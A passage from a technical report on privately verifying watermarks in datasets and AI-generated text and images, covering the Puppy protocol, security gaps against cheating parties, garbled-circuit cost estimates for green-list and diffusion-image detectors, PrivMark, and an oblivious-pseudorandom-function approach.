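These tokens are unrelated to a language model's tokens. The prototype makes the shares with XOR. Suppose the encryption key is 1011. The owner draws a random string, say 0110, as the holder's share and gives the helper 1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101. XORing the two shares gives back 1011. Either share alone could belong to any four-bit key, so it reveals nothing about the key.

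The encryption step keeps the holder's share short. The secrets for the watermarks that İşler and colleagues tried ranged from 80 bytes to 17 megabytes. But decrypting a 2-kilobyte secret with AES in a garbled circuit takes about 125 runs of the cipher, which with half gates would add roughly 26 megabytes of communication to every query. The garbled-circuit version, Puppy-2PC, therefore leaves out the encryption and splits the watermark key itself. The shares are then as long as the key, but recombining them needs only XOR gates, which add no communication.

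### How the holder and the helper run a query

To test a piece of content, the content holder sends the identifier to the helper over an anonymous network such as Tor, and the helper looks up the matching key share. Both parties have already agreed on a circuit that XORs the two shares to rebuild the watermark key and then runs the detector on the holder's content. The helper garbles this circuit and sends it to the holder, along with the labels for the helper's share and the decoding table. The holder gets the labels for its own share and content by oblivious transfer, evaluates the circuit and decodes the result. It doesn't send the result back, so only the holder learns whether the watermark is present.

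The watermark key exists only as wire labels during this process, and neither party sees it. The helper can repeat the process with a new garbled circuit as often as the holder asks.

The paper sets out six requirements for such a protocol, three on how the system works and three on security.

| Requirement | Meaning | What Puppy-2PC relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Owner-free verification | The holder can test without contacting the owner | The helper stores the other share |
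| Unlimited verification | The holder can test any number of times | The shares stay valid and the helper garbles afresh |
| Holder friendliness | An ordinary laptop is enough | A circuit of manageable size |
| Secret protection | Only the owner learns the watermark key | Secret sharing, garbling and no collusion |
| Asset protection | Only the holder learns anything about the content | Oblivious transfer |
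| Privacy | Outsiders learn nothing of dealings between owner and holder | The anonymous network |

The privacy requirement doesn't hide which identifier each query concerns from the helper, a limit acknowledged in the paper. The helper can therefore count how often people test a given asset, even if it doesn't know who they are. If the owner gives every buyer a separately marked copy, as the protocol allows, each identifier belongs to one buyer, and the helper can link all of that buyer's queries.

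The security definition compares Puppy with an ideal functionality, an imaginary trusted party that handles both phases. In the first phase, it receives the original asset from the owner, creates the watermark key, marked asset, identifier and tokens, and distributes them. In the second, it takes an identifier, a share and an asset from the holder and the database of shares from the helper. It aborts if the identifier is missing from the database or doesn't match the asset. Otherwise it runs the detector and sends the holder the result.

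### Enclaves, homomorphic encryption and functional encryption

İşler and colleagues compared four ways for the two parties to compute with their shares of the key. They built two of these, Puppy-2PC and Puppy-TEE.

Puppy-TEE uses a trusted execution environment, or enclave, on the helper's machine. An enclave is a protected area of a processor that the rest of the computer, including its operating system, cannot read. In a procedure called remote attestation, the processor signs a statement of which program the enclave is running. The holder checks the statement, then sends its content and key share over a connection encrypted all the way into the enclave. The program fetches the helper's share, recovers the watermark key, runs the detector, returns the answer and erases everything.

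An enclave runs ordinary software at close to ordinary speed, so it can run almost any detector. But the watermark key is unencrypted inside the chip, and its secrecy depends on the manufacturer. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from Intel's SGX enclaves, which the prototype uses, by observing side effects such as memory access patterns. İşler and colleagues cite many of these attacks but exclude them from their analysis. They offer Puppy-2PC for settings where no enclave is available or people do not want to trust one.

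Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer run any function on encrypted data without decrypting it. The helper could encrypt its share under its own public key and send it to the holder, who would run the whole detector on ciphertexts and return an encrypted result for the helper to decrypt. But this gives the heaviest work to the holder, who has the weakest computer, and guarding against a dishonest helper would require further proofs. If the helper did the work instead, the encryption would have to use the holder's public key, and İşler and colleagues object that the helper could recognise the holder by that key. Generating a new key pair for each query would seem to avoid this, though the paper doesn't discuss the option.

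In functional encryption, a special decryption key reveals one function of the encrypted data and nothing else. The helper would encrypt its share and give the holder a key that reveals only the detector's output. Again, the holder has to do the heavy computation, and on privacy grounds the paper rejects moving it to the helper.

The researchers therefore rejected both methods for the burden they place on the content holder, not for weak secrecy. They rated the overhead of the four methods as low, moderate or high, and reported no measurements for the two they rejected. They rated communication as low to moderate for the encryption methods and moderate to high for garbled circuits, which proved to be the bigger problem.

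### What the 2023 prototype measured

The researchers converted four existing watermarks, but ran only one of them as a garbled circuit.

| Watermark | What it marks | Size of the secret | Time in the enclave | As a garbled circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqyWM | Datasets | 2 kB | about 0.1 ms | about 16 s, 1.9 GB sent |
| OBT-WM | Numerical databases | 80 bytes | order of milliseconds | not run |
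| IMG-WM | Black-and-white images | 240 kB | order of milliseconds | not run |
| DNN-WM | Neural networks | 17 MB | about 15 s | not run |

None of the four schemes watermarks the output of a generative model. The image scheme handles only pictures whose pixels are pure black or pure white, and detects its watermark by combining two secret images with XOR. The neural-network scheme trains a classifier to mislabel 100 secret pictures, then checks whether a suspect model makes the same mistakes. The neural-network scheme was slow because it needed more than the roughly 100 megabytes of protected memory available in the enclave.

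*FreqyWM* (2022) hides a watermark in how often certain values appear in a dataset. Suppose one web address appears 1,043 times in a browsing log and another 921 times, a difference of 122. A keyed hash of the two addresses gives the number 59, and 122 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 59. The owner removes two entries of the first address and adds two of the second. The difference is now 118, which is twice 59, so the remainder is zero. The detector goes through a secret list of such pairs, counts those whose remainder is close to zero, and accepts if the count reaches a threshold.

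This computation takes a tenth of a millisecond as ordinary code but needs a large circuit. At 32 bytes per AND gate, 1.9 gigabytes corresponds to almost 60 million gates, about as many as 9,000 AES encryptions need. The lookup probably accounts for part of this size. A normal program reads the entry for a given web address directly. A circuit that did so would reveal which addresses are on the secret list, so it has to compare each secret value with every entry or hide the access in some other way that also adds a lot of work. Dividing by secret numbers also takes many gates.

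İşler and colleagues report that the garbled version is about 160,000 times slower than the enclave. That exaggerates the difference a user would notice, because the enclave's 0.1 milliseconds excludes the time to open a connection. Opening one with attestation took about 6.5 milliseconds, so a complete enclave query took under 7 milliseconds and the garbled version was roughly 2,400 times slower. The garbled version's 16 seconds were measured on a single type of cloud machine and don't show the delay a home connection would add. Transferring 1.9 gigabytes takes about two and a half minutes at 100 megabits per second and 25 minutes at 10 megabits per second. The protocol also sends this traffic through an anonymous network, which usually slows it further. The paper describes the burden on the holder as "reasonable", with the quotation marks in the original.

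These figures come from running one dataset watermark in a general-purpose framework in 2023. A green-list detector does quite different arithmetic, so the figures are a poor guide to the resources a text query would need today.

### Whether the garbled version withstands a cheating party

The paper's adversary may corrupt either the holder or the helper, and a corrupted party "can arbitrarily deviate from the protocol". Protection against such an adversary is called malicious security, which the prototype does not provide. İşler and colleagues ran Yao's protocol with half gates in MP-SPDZ, a software framework for comparing secure-computation protocols. The framework's documentation, *Getting Started*, lists Yao's garbled circuits only under semi-honest security. For two parties who may cheat, the framework now offers a different garbling protocol, BMR, which generates the circuit using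 a maliciously secure computation. The documentation also warns that the software may not have had the security review that production code should have.

A cheating holder is less of a concern, because Yao's protocol already withstands a malicious evaluator as long as the oblivious transfer does too. However, the protocol as written needs to run the oblivious transfers before the helper sends the garbled circuit. In the current order, the holder can choose its input after seeing the circuit, and the usual security proofs for garbling do not cover that case.

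The helper garbles the circuit, so it can fix the result in advance like any malicious garbler. In Puppy it can also try to learn the watermark key by garbling a circuit that outputs one bit of the holder's share. If the holder then reveals the result, the helper combines that bit with its own share to get one bit of the key. It can do the same for the next bit on the next query.

The paper proves the enclave version secure but omits the proof for the garbled version, on the grounds that it would be very similar. The enclave proof assumes that the processor runs the agreed program even if the helper is malicious. A garbled circuit doesn't guarantee this, so the omitted proof would fail for plain half-gate garbling. Replacing Yao's protocol with authenticated garbling would make a proof against a malicious helper realistic.

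Even then, either party could enter a false share. Flipping a few bits of a share makes the detector run with the wrong key, so a marked asset will normally test as unmarked. Because Puppy-2PC splits the watermark key directly with XOR, flipping any bit of a share flips the same bit of the key. The holder can therefore change chosen bits of the key and see how the detector answers, which may reveal something about the key. To prevent this, the circuit would have to check that the shares are genuine, for example by comparing them with authentication tags that the owner issued. İşler and colleagues mention verifiable secret sharing, in which the parties can detect false shares, as a possible extension.

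### Where the protocol and its ideal functionality part ways

The ideal functionality runs the detector only if the identifier matches the asset, but neither version of the protocol checks this. The paper suggests computing the identifier from the owner's name, the asset's metadata and the date, but the prototype uses a random number, which nobody can recompute from the asset.

If the protocol enforced the check strictly, a holder could test only the exact asset it had bought, not an altered copy that someone else was selling. Testing altered copies is the main reason for having a robust watermark, and the rest of the paper assumes that holders can do it. The paper proposes that the helper store past answers and reuse them for similar assets, and it warns of a holder who keeps modifying a database and retesting it.

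The mismatch also affects the enclave proof. Suppose a dishonest buyer changes one entry in a dataset and submits it with the correct identifier and share. The real protocol runs the detector, which finds the mark. The ideal functionality aborts or, if the simulator follows the paper's instructions and submits a random share, runs the detector with a meaningless key. The buyer can therefore distinguish the two, which the security definition says no efficient test should be able to do. Removing the check from the ideal functionality would repair this part of the proof but weaken the security guarantee. Puppy would then keep the key hidden while letting a holder run the detector on any content.

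The FreqyWM test revealed more than a yes or no. To save time, the researchers removed the frequency compilation and the final threshold comparison from the garbled circuit. The holder can safely compile the frequencies alone because they come from its own data. Without the comparison, however, the circuit must show the holder the number of matching pairs. İşler and colleagues write that this does not violate the underlying security, but their ideal functionality returns only the verdict. Removing the comparison saved very little time, since comparing two small numbers takes a few dozen gates out of tens of millions.

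### Collusion and dishonest owners

The adversary in Puppy may corrupt the holder or the helper, but not both. Puppy's security depends mostly on this assumption, because the two could recover the watermark key by XORing their shares, without breaking any cryptography.

The holder and the helper could be the same party, since a helper can buy the asset under another name and receive a holder's share like any other customer. In a data marketplace, the owner can limit the damage by drawing a new key for each asset, so that the helper learns only the key to the dataset it bought. An AI provider that uses one key for all of its model's output lacks this protection, because the helper could recover that key with any one holder's share.

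İşler and colleagues suggest using several helpers. Each helper can hold a share that works with the holder's, so testing continues as long as one helper is available. This improves reliability, but it also gives a dishonest holder more potential accomplices, and the holder needs only one. Alternatively, the owner can set a threshold that requires the holder to combine its share with those of several helpers. An attacker then has to corrupt all of those helpers, but each query involves more parties and goes beyond the two-party protocol the researchers tested.

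The paper also assumes an honest owner. Its ideal functionality includes this assumption by having the trusted party create the watermark key and the shares. A real owner can distribute the wrong asset, or hand out shares of a random string so that every test comes back negative. İşler and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious owner could make verification meaningless. As future work, they suggest requiring the owner to prove that each message in the first phase is correct.

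A seller has little reason to sabotage a test that protects its own property, but an AI provider may have one. Handing detection to an independent helper does not prevent sabotage by itself, because the helper can only work with the share that the provider supplied. Unless the provider has publicly committed to its key and shown that the shares match it, it can make even an honest helper return a false answer.

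### A text found online comes without a token

In Puppy, the buyer receives a share and an identifier with the asset, but a teacher who reads an essay or an editor who finds an image online has neither.

If the provider published the holder's share on its website, the helper could read it too. If the provider issued shares on request, it would have to be online for each new user, and the helper could register as a user. The provider could instead use a different key for each customer's output, so that a leaked key would affect only one customer, but a reader who didn't know which customer had generated a text would have to test it against every key.

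A more suitable arrangement for AI output would split the key among two or more helpers and give the content holder no share. The holder would contribute only the text. The key would be safe as long as the helpers did not all collude, no matter how many people could run tests. But this would require a computation among at least three parties rather than two.

The simplest alternative is to do without the helper. Puppy's helper lets a seller with a laptop go offline, but an AI provider already runs servers continuously, so it can garble the circuits itself without sharing its key. A helper is still useful if the provider might refuse to answer or go out of business while its texts are still in circulation.

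The reader also needs to know whose key to test. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) notes that detection for deployed SynthID-Text models requires their configuration, which is available only by application. For computer code, *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026) describes a service that tests each submission against the keys of all registered providers. At about 40 milliseconds per key, checking the keys of every large provider takes less than a second.

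Under two-party computation, each key needs its own garbled circuit. If each circuit took the same resources as the FreqyWM test, ten keys would require 160 seconds and 19 gigabytes. A smaller detector would reduce those figures, but not the false alarms. If each test wrongly flags one unmarked text in 100,000, ten tests together flag about one in 10,000. Keeping the original rate requires a stricter threshold for every key, which makes short or edited texts harder to recognise. Testing only the most likely provider's key avoids both problems, but reveals to that provider's helper which company the reader suspects.

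### Work since 2023

*Puppy* (2023) has a single version on public record, submitted on 14 December 2023. İşler defended a doctoral thesis on data ownership on 1 December 2025. One of its three questions, according to IMDEA Networks' *PhD Thesis defense* (2025), was how to prove ownership publicly without disclosing the underlying secrets. As part of DataBri-X, a European research project, IMDEA Networks (2025) developed the dataset watermark, FreqyWM, into a tool for marking institutional data.

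The problem Puppy addressed is still unsettled for AI output. In their 2025 survey of image watermarks, Cao and colleagues list decentralised verification as an open question and suggest cryptographic protocols as a research direction.

Two other proposals delegate detection differently. *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* (2026) presents TTP-Detect, in which a trusted third party judges from the text alone whether it carries a watermark. The third party holds no key that could be stolen, but it reads the text, so the method doesn't suit confidential documents. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026) proposes giving the tester a detection key to use locally, which keeps the content private. Each key works only for outputs whose attributes satisfy a set policy, and all other marked outputs look unmarked to the key's holder. A provider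 could, for example, give a school a key that covers only the output of its educational service. If that key leaked, the provider's other output would stay protected, but anyone who obtained the key could test essays from that service without limit and without the provider noticing.

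## What a text or image detector costs as a circuit

*Puppy* needed 16 seconds and 1.9 gigabytes to test a dataset watermark, but there seem to be no published measurements of a garbled-circuit detector for watermarks in language-model text or diffusion-model images. The sizes below are therefore this report's own calculations unless a source is named. They assume half gates, which take 32 bytes per AND gate and nothing per XOR gate. The sizes range from about one megabyte to more than a terabyte, depending mostly on how much of the detector involves the secret.

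### Keeping public work outside the circuit

The circuit should contain only the steps that combine the key with the content. Each party can do everything else alone, at normal speed. For example, the content holder can split its text into tokens with the provider's published tokenizer before the protocol starts.

The green-list score shows how much this can save. For a text with n scored tokens, of which G are green, the usual score is

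z = (G − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ)),

where γ is the green fraction. Division and square roots take many gates, but G is the only number here that depends on the key. Duan and colleagues make the same observation about their zero-knowledge proofs, which cover the count and leave the score to the verifier. In a garbled circuit, the parties can calculate beforehand the smallest G that passes, such as 131 out of 200, and the circuit only has to compare two whole numbers.

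The circuit cannot check work done outside it, so a dishonest holder can enter values that did not come from any real text or image. The design has to account for this.

### Why a permuted green list is expensive

In the original green-list scheme, the seed puts the whole vocabulary in a random order, and the first γN of the N tokens are green. A token's colour therefore depends on the positions of all the others. An ordinary program shuffles the list and checks where the token landed. A circuit could instead give every token a random number and count how many are smaller than the tested token's number. If one run of the AES cipher supplies four 32-bit numbers, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens takes 12,500 runs. Finding the colour of a single token then takes about 2.1 gigabytes, and a 200-token text takes 420 gigabytes.

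Luan and colleagues ran into this problem when designing their oblivious protocol. They note that the natural tool for a hidden membership test, private set intersection, also becomes more expensive as the vocabulary grows. Duan and colleagues found that proving a sort in zero knowledge was "highly inefficient". Both teams replaced the permuted list with a pointwise rule. They feed the context c and the token t into a keyed function F, read the output as a number between 0 and 1, and call the token green if

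F(k, c‖t) < γ,

where k is the key and ‖ means that one string follows the other. The rule involves no other token, so the size of the vocabulary hardly matters. The green list no longer contains exactly γN tokens, but the difference is negligible. With 50,000 tokens and γ = ½, the number of green tokens varies around 25,000 with a standard deviation of about 112.

Storing the colours in a secret table doesn't solve the problem either. Duan and colleagues mention a variant that uses one fixed green list for all contexts and resists removal better. The circuit would then have to pick one of the table's 50,000 bits without revealing which one. This takes about 50,000 AND gates per token, or 1.6 megabytes, ten times as much as computing the colour with AES.

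The pointwise rule slows generation because the provider's software may have to evaluate the function for every candidate token. Luan and colleagues measured 429 milliseconds per token when their software tested a whole vocabulary of roughly 152,000 tokens, compared with 25 milliseconds without a watermark. They reduced this to 31 milliseconds by drawing a token from the model's distribution and testing only that one. The software keeps a green token, keeps a red one with probability e^(−δ), and otherwise draws again. With a bonus of δ = 3, this takes about 1.9 draws on average and gives exactly the same probabilities as adding the bonus to every green token.

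### A green-list detector, gate by gate

If each token's colour depends on the two tokens before it, as in Luan and colleagues' default setting, the token and its context together take up 48 bits. This fits in the 128-bit block that AES encrypts in one call.

With free XOR, the only part of AES that adds to the communication is the S-box, a small substitution table. AES-128 applies it 16 times in each of ten rounds and another 40 times while expanding the key. At 32 AND gates per S-box, a full run takes about 6,400. If the calls share one expanded key, each call needs only its own 160 S-boxes, which take 5,120 AND gates, or 0.16 megabytes per token. If the key owner garbles the circuit, it can expand the key itself and enter the result, so the circuit doesn't need to include the key expansion.

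| Step for 200 scored tokens | AND gates | Data sent |
|---|---|---|
| Keyed function: 200 AES calls | 1,024,000 | 32.8 MB |
| Comparison with γ = ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Counting the green tokens | 197 | 6 kB |
| Comparing the count with 131 | about 8 | under 1 kB |
| Labels for the expanded key | none | 23 kB |
| Oblivious transfers for the text | none | 0.16 MB |

The comparison takes no gates because a number is below one half exactly when its first bit is 0. The count takes few gates because one AND gate can add three bits of the same place value. The last row is based on 48 bytes per transfer. The garbler sends two masked labels of 16 bytes each, and the holder sends about 16 bytes more in the standard method of extending a few transfers into many. The 202 tokens of 16 bits each require 3,232 transfers, which together use about as much data as one AES call.

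The two parties exchange about 33 megabytes in total, which takes under three seconds at 100 megabits per second and 26 seconds at 10. Computation should take less time than sending the data. At the 2.1 milliseconds per AES run that Wang, Ranellucci and Katz measured for semi-honest Yao, 200 runs would take 0.4 seconds. Cui and colleagues' authenticated garbling would protect against malicious parties and add less than a megabyte in the direction that carries more data.

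A different keyed function could change the total considerably. Duan and colleagues' rule uses two nested hashes for each token, one for the seed and one for the colour, which would roughly double the circuit. Their preferred hash functions, such as Poseidon, suit zero-knowledge proofs because they consist mainly of additions and multiplications of very large numbers, but multiplying such numbers in a Boolean circuit takes many gates. Poseidon repeatedly raises numbers of roughly 250 bits to the fifth power. Each time, this takes three multiplications, which need more than 180,000 AND gates by the schoolbook method, about the same number as 36 AES calls. A provider that wanted to offer both garbled detection and zero-knowledge proofs for the same watermark would have to use a function that is poorly suited to one of them.

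The circuit must also ensure that no combination of context and token counts twice. A text of one word repeated 202 times contains the same combination 200 times. If the circuit counts all of them, it outputs yes exactly when that combination is green, so the holder learns a colour with a single query. Finding duplicates inside the circuit by comparing every pair of positions would take almost as much data as all the AES calls. It uses less data to have the holder remove duplicates and enter the combinations in sorted order. The circuit then checks only that each one is larger than the one before, which adds about 0.6 megabytes, including the extra transfers. The garbler learns how many distinct combinations the text contains, and the holder can still ask about any set of combinations.

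### SynthID-Text's extra layers

SynthID-Text's detector adds up one secret bit per token from each layer, where a layer is one round of the tournament. In the version that Duan and colleagues adapted for proofs, each layer needs its own hash. With 30 layers and one AES call per layer, for example, the circuit needs 4.9 megabytes per token, or about one gigabyte for 200 tokens.

Most of this is avoidable. An AES call produces 128 pseudorandom bits and each layer needs only one, so a single call per token could supply all 30 layers. The count would then cover 6,000 bits instead of 200, which adds only 0.2 megabytes to the 33-megabyte total.

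The provider would have to make this change when it inserts the watermark, because the detector must use the same function. Duan and colleagues describe the original method as a simple number generator that picks entries from a table of 65,536 random bits. If that table is secret, each lookup takes about one AND gate per entry, or 2.1 megabytes. Thirty lookups for each of 200 tokens would require almost 13 gigabytes. Detecting the watermark in texts already in circulation may therefore require a far larger circuit than detecting a watermark designed for private detection.

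### PrivMark and the price of a private neural network

*PrivMark* (Fargues, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest measured system for language-model text, which uses three parties and secret sharing instead of a garbled circuit. Fargues, Dong and colleagues chose a watermark called PostMark because it resists paraphrasing relatively well. PostMark is added to finished text. A neural network called an embedding model turns the text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The software compares this list with a secret table that assigns a random list of numbers to each word in a vocabulary. It picks the words whose lists are most similar, and a language model rewrites the text to include them. To detect the mark, the original scheme embeds the suspect text, works out which words it should contain and counts how many are there.

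PrivMark splits every secret number x into three random parts with x = x₁ + x₂ + x₃. Each of the three computing parties holds two of the parts. The parties can add shared numbers without communicating but have to exchange messages to multiply them. The protocol assumes that all three follow the rules and that at most one tries to learn more than it should. Any two parties together hold all three parts, so they could reconstruct every input. Two-party computation gives a key owner a stronger guarantee, because the key stays safe as long as the owner is honest.

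The researchers used an open embedding model, e5-base, and GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They tested the system on one server under three simulated network conditions.

| Operation | Without protection | One machine | Local network | Wide-area network | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding a text | 1.2 s | 24 s | 38 s | 393 s | 2.3 GB |
| Rewriting with GPT-2, 50 tokens | 58 s | 1,267 s | 1,551 s | over an hour | 71 GB |
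| Complete detection | 1.2 s | 172 s | 322 s | 4,037 s | 26.8 GB |

Detection over the wide-area network took 67 minutes, although sending 26.8 gigabytes at the simulated 400 megabits per second takes only nine minutes. The parties probably spent most of the remaining time waiting for messages, since they exchange them repeatedly and each one takes 10 milliseconds to arrive. Yao's protocol avoids this delay because it uses a fixed number of messages.

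PrivMark's detection protocol does not help someone who has the content but not the key, because the user must supply the secret list of watermark words along with the text. The other private input is the embedding model, which was public in the experiments, so the user could have run the whole test alone in about a second. The protocol is useful only if the embedding model is secret.

The reported accuracy is also hard to interpret. Fargues and colleagues tested the detector on about 70 examples generated by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It found the watermark in every original text, in 91.2% of paraphrased texts and in 79.4% of texts from which they had removed some of the watermark words. It also flagged 13.2% of unrelated texts, more than 13,000 times the one-in-100,000 rate used above. One published example is a passage on quantum computing whose "watermark words" include "qubits", "superposition"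 and "entanglement". Almost any text on the subject would contain these words, so false alarms would probably be even more common among texts on the same topic.

The paper's example of insertion has a similar weakness. GPT-2 was supposed to include the words "lyrical" and "lawyer" in a sentence about the Good Samaritan, but its reply contains neither. The protected and unprotected versions gave the same reply, which shows that the cryptography worked even though the watermarking failed. In a revised version of the paper, Fargues and colleagues acknowledge that they used older models and leave larger ones to future work. The running times still show how long it takes to run even a modest neural network privately.

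### Images with a public inversion

The estimates for image watermarks depend on whether the holder can run the neural network alone. If the mark is hidden in a diffusion model's starting noise, the holder can do this when the model is public. Gunn and colleagues tested their watermark on Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open model that generates pictures of 512 × 512 pixels from 16,384 random numbers. To recover those numbers without the prompt or the key, the software compresses the picture with the model's encoder, then runs 50 steps of the diffusion process in reverse.

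The image holder can recover the noise on its own computer, preferably with a good graphics card, and give the circuit only the result. For the simplest watermarks, the circuit then only has to correlate the noise with the key. In basic Gaussian Shading, the key is a fixed pattern of 16,384 plus and minus signs. The circuit compares the recovered signs with the key using only XOR gates, then counts the matches using about 16,400 AND gates. The total communication, including the oblivious transfers, is 1.3 megabytes.

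The circuit can be this small because the watermark's pattern never changes, but a fixed pattern can also be learned from examples without the key. Gunn and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognise Gaussian Shading this way. The same classifier did no better than chance on images marked with their pseudorandom code.

But many commercial image models are secret. Without the model's weights, the holder cannot run the inversion, and running 50 steps of a large diffusion model under encryption is infeasible. Publishing the weights also makes attacks easier, because anyone who has the encoder can look for small pixel changes that alter the recovered noise as much as possible. In Gunn and colleagues' test, a moderately strong version of this attack left the detection rate above 95% and visibly damaged the picture. They suggest keeping the encoder private as a defence, but then the holder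 could not run the inversion locally.

### The parity checks of a pseudorandom code

With the paper's settings, the key in Gunn and colleagues' scheme contains about 16,000 parity checks, each covering three of the 16,384 positions. The key also contains a random pattern of sign flips. After the detector undoes these flips, the three signs in each check multiply to +1 in a valid codeword. The encoder flips just under 2% of the signs to hide this structure, so even a perfectly recovered codeword passes only about 15,200 checks.

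A picture that someone made without the key passes each check with probability one half, because the secret flips are random. Unlike the coin-toss assumption for green lists, this holds exactly, for any picture chosen independently of the key. If the detector uses only the signs, Gunn and colleagues' bound on false positives becomes

passed − failed ≥ √(2r ln(1/F)),

where r is the number of checks and F the tolerated rate. For r = 16,000 and F = 1 in 100,000, the right-hand side is 607, so a picture needs to pass 8,304 checks. If editing and imperfect inversion make a quarter of the recovered signs wrong, a marked picture still passes about 8,900.

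A parity check is an XOR, but it needs AND gates here because the positions are secret. If the circuit connected the three wires directly, the holder would see which ones the check uses. The obvious solution is to AND every sign with a secret bit that indicates whether the check uses it. This takes 16,384 AND gates per check and 262 million in total, or 8.4 gigabytes.

Oblivious transfer can do this step with much less data. For each position, the key owner offers two 16,000-bit strings, with one bit per check. The first string is random, and the second is a copy with the bits flipped for the checks that use that position. The holder picks a string according to the sign it recovered there. After 16,384 transfers, the holder XORs the strings it received. Each bit of the result is the outcome of one check, masked by a random bit that only the owner knows. A small garbled circuit then removes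 the masks, counts the passed checks and compares the count with 8,304.

Each string is 2,000 bytes long. The two parties can derive the random string from the transfer itself, so the owner sends only one string per position, or 33 megabytes in total. The garbled circuit and its inputs add a little over one megabyte. An image detector of this kind would therefore need about as much data as the detector for a 200-token text. The estimate covers semi-honest parties only. A malicious holder could change some of the masked bits before entering them into the circuit, and preventing this would require extra checks.

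Checks that involve more positions make the watermark harder to find without the key, but also more fragile. Finding a three-position check by brute force takes on the order of 16,384² attempts, about 270 million, which a determined attacker can manage. Gunn and colleagues therefore recommend seven positions where secrecy matters most. Using seven would not change the size of the transfers, because each string would still have one bit per check. But with a quarter of the signs wrong, a marked picture would pass fewer than 60 more checks than an unmarked one, far below the 304 needed to reach the threshold.

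In *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles*, Christ, Golowich and colleagues (2025) point out that all earlier pseudorandom codes are open to attacks that run much faster than exponential search. Their new code seems to avoid this problem, but its detector would need a separate circuit estimate.

### Rounding near the threshold

Gunn and colleagues' actual detector is more sensitive than one that counts signs, because it gives more weight to numbers further from zero. It converts each recovered number zᵢ into a confidence between −1 and 1,

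sᵢ = erf(zᵢ / √(2σ²(1 + σ²))),

where erf is the error function from statistics and σ is the expected size of the inversion error. With the default setting, a recovered value of 2 gives a confidence of 0.70, while 0.1 gives only 0.04. The detector adjusts these values for the flips in the key and multiplies the three that belong to each check w to get ŝ_w. After some algebra, the published test becomes

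Σ A_w ≥ √(2 ln(1/F) · Σ A_w²), with A_w = ½ ln((1 + ŝ_w) / (1 − ŝ_w)).

The holder can compute the error function outside the circuit, but the products and logarithms depend on secret positions. The circuit would also have to move a number at least eight bits long for each position, instead of a single sign. A rough estimate for the whole test is several hundred megabytes.

Ordinary software computes such formulas in floating-point arithmetic, which takes many gates in a circuit. A circuit would use fixed-point numbers, meaning whole numbers with an agreed position for the decimal point, and replace the logarithm with a table or an approximation. These changes introduce small errors, so a picture close to the threshold can pass the software test and fail the circuit version, or the reverse.

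Rounding need not increase false positives. The proof behind the threshold relies only on the key giving each A_w a random sign, so it still holds if the circuit rounds the magnitudes of the A_w, provided the circuit treats positive and negative values alike and uses the same rounded values on both sides of the inequality. The circuit can avoid computing the square root by squaring both sides.

The circuit and the provider's own software could still give different results, for example if only the software detects a watermark in a picture. The parties can settle beforehand which result counts by making the circuit's exact arithmetic the official definition of the test.

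This does not cover the inversion, which the holder runs in floating-point arithmetic on its own hardware. Two graphics cards can produce slightly different results, so numbers very close to zero may change sign. Each sign affects about three checks on average, so a few sign changes are enough to reverse a borderline result. A green-list detector does not have this problem because tokens and counts are whole numbers, so every correct implementation gives the same answer.

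### When the extractor itself is the secret

If the extractor network is the secret, the holder can do almost nothing in advance, and the circuit has to contain the whole network. A single layer with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 3 × 3 filters performs 604 million multiplications on a 128 × 128 pixel image. With 8-bit numbers, each multiplication takes about 64 AND gates, so this one layer would need 1.2 terabytes.

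Practical systems for running networks privately therefore do the multiplications with secret sharing or homomorphic encryption instead of garbled circuits, which they often keep for steps such as comparisons. One run of PrivMark's embedding model took 2.3 gigabytes and between 24 and 393 seconds, with three parties who all followed the protocol. A run would probably take longer between a key owner and a content holder who do not trust each other and have no third party to help. Proofs about a secret extractor also have to cover the entire network.

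A provider can avoid most of this by publishing the network and keeping only a small secret for the final comparison. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (Singhi, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that splits the work this way, using fingerprints instead of watermarks. An adapted public network reduces each image to 96 bits that stay nearly the same after cropping or compression. Only these bits enter the encrypted part, which compares them with a registry of fingerprints from generated images.

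In a garbled circuit, comparing two such fingerprints would take about 100 AND gates, or 3.2 kilobytes. The circuit has to repeat the comparison for every registry entry, so a registry of a million images would require 3.2 gigabytes per query, whereas a watermark needs no registry. Publishing the network also lets attackers compute which small pixel changes would alter a fingerprint most. Singhi and colleagues trained their network on such attacks to make it more resistant.

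## Detection through an oblivious pseudorandom function

A green-list detector uses the key only to determine the colour of each token in its context. A protocol for just this step, such as an oblivious pseudorandom function (OPRF), can be much more efficient than a garbled circuit for the whole detector. In an OPRF, a server holds a key and a client holds an input. The client learns the keyed function's value on that input but nothing else about the key, and the server learns neither the input nor the value. *Gold OPRF* (Yang, Benhamouda and colleagues) describes an OPRF as a specialised form of two-party computation. OPRFs are already used in password protocols and to find the entries that two private lists have in common. In the verifiable form (VOPRF), the server also proves that it used a key to which it had publicly committed.

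VOW, the protocol by Luan and colleagues, applies a verifiable oblivious pseudorandom function to green-list text watermarks. For a 200-token text, the two parties exchange about 13 kilobytes, compared with about 33 megabytes for the garbled circuit estimated above. But the holder learns the colour of every token, whereas a garbled circuit can limit the output to the final yes or no.

### The setup record

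Before using a secret watermark key, its owner publishes a signed setup record. The key is a large random number s, and the record contains the matching public key gˢ, where g is a fixed public value. Anyone can check a proof against the public key, but today's computers cannot feasibly compute s from it.

The record also fixes the rest of the detector: the tokenizer, the number of preceding tokens that count as context (two by default), the green fraction γ, the rule for repeated combinations, and the statistical test with its tolerated false-positive rate. This prevents either party from changing the test after seeing a result. The owner also states which model outputs it will mark.

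The provider only promises that it watermarks text with the key whose record it publishes. If it published a record for a key it never uses, every test would come back negative, which would be the correct result for that key. Outsiders can check for this by generating texts with the provider's model and testing them. Luan and colleagues do not include this check in the protocol.

### How the holder gets a colour without showing the text

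The content holder first splits the text into tokens and lists each distinct combination of context and token once. Call such a combination x. Its colour depends on the function

F(s, x) = H₂(x, H₁(x)ˢ).

H₁ is a public hash function that turns x into an element of a group, a set of values that the parties can multiply together. H₂ is an ordinary hash function. Under the pointwise rule from the previous section, the token is green if the output of F, read as a fraction, is below γ.

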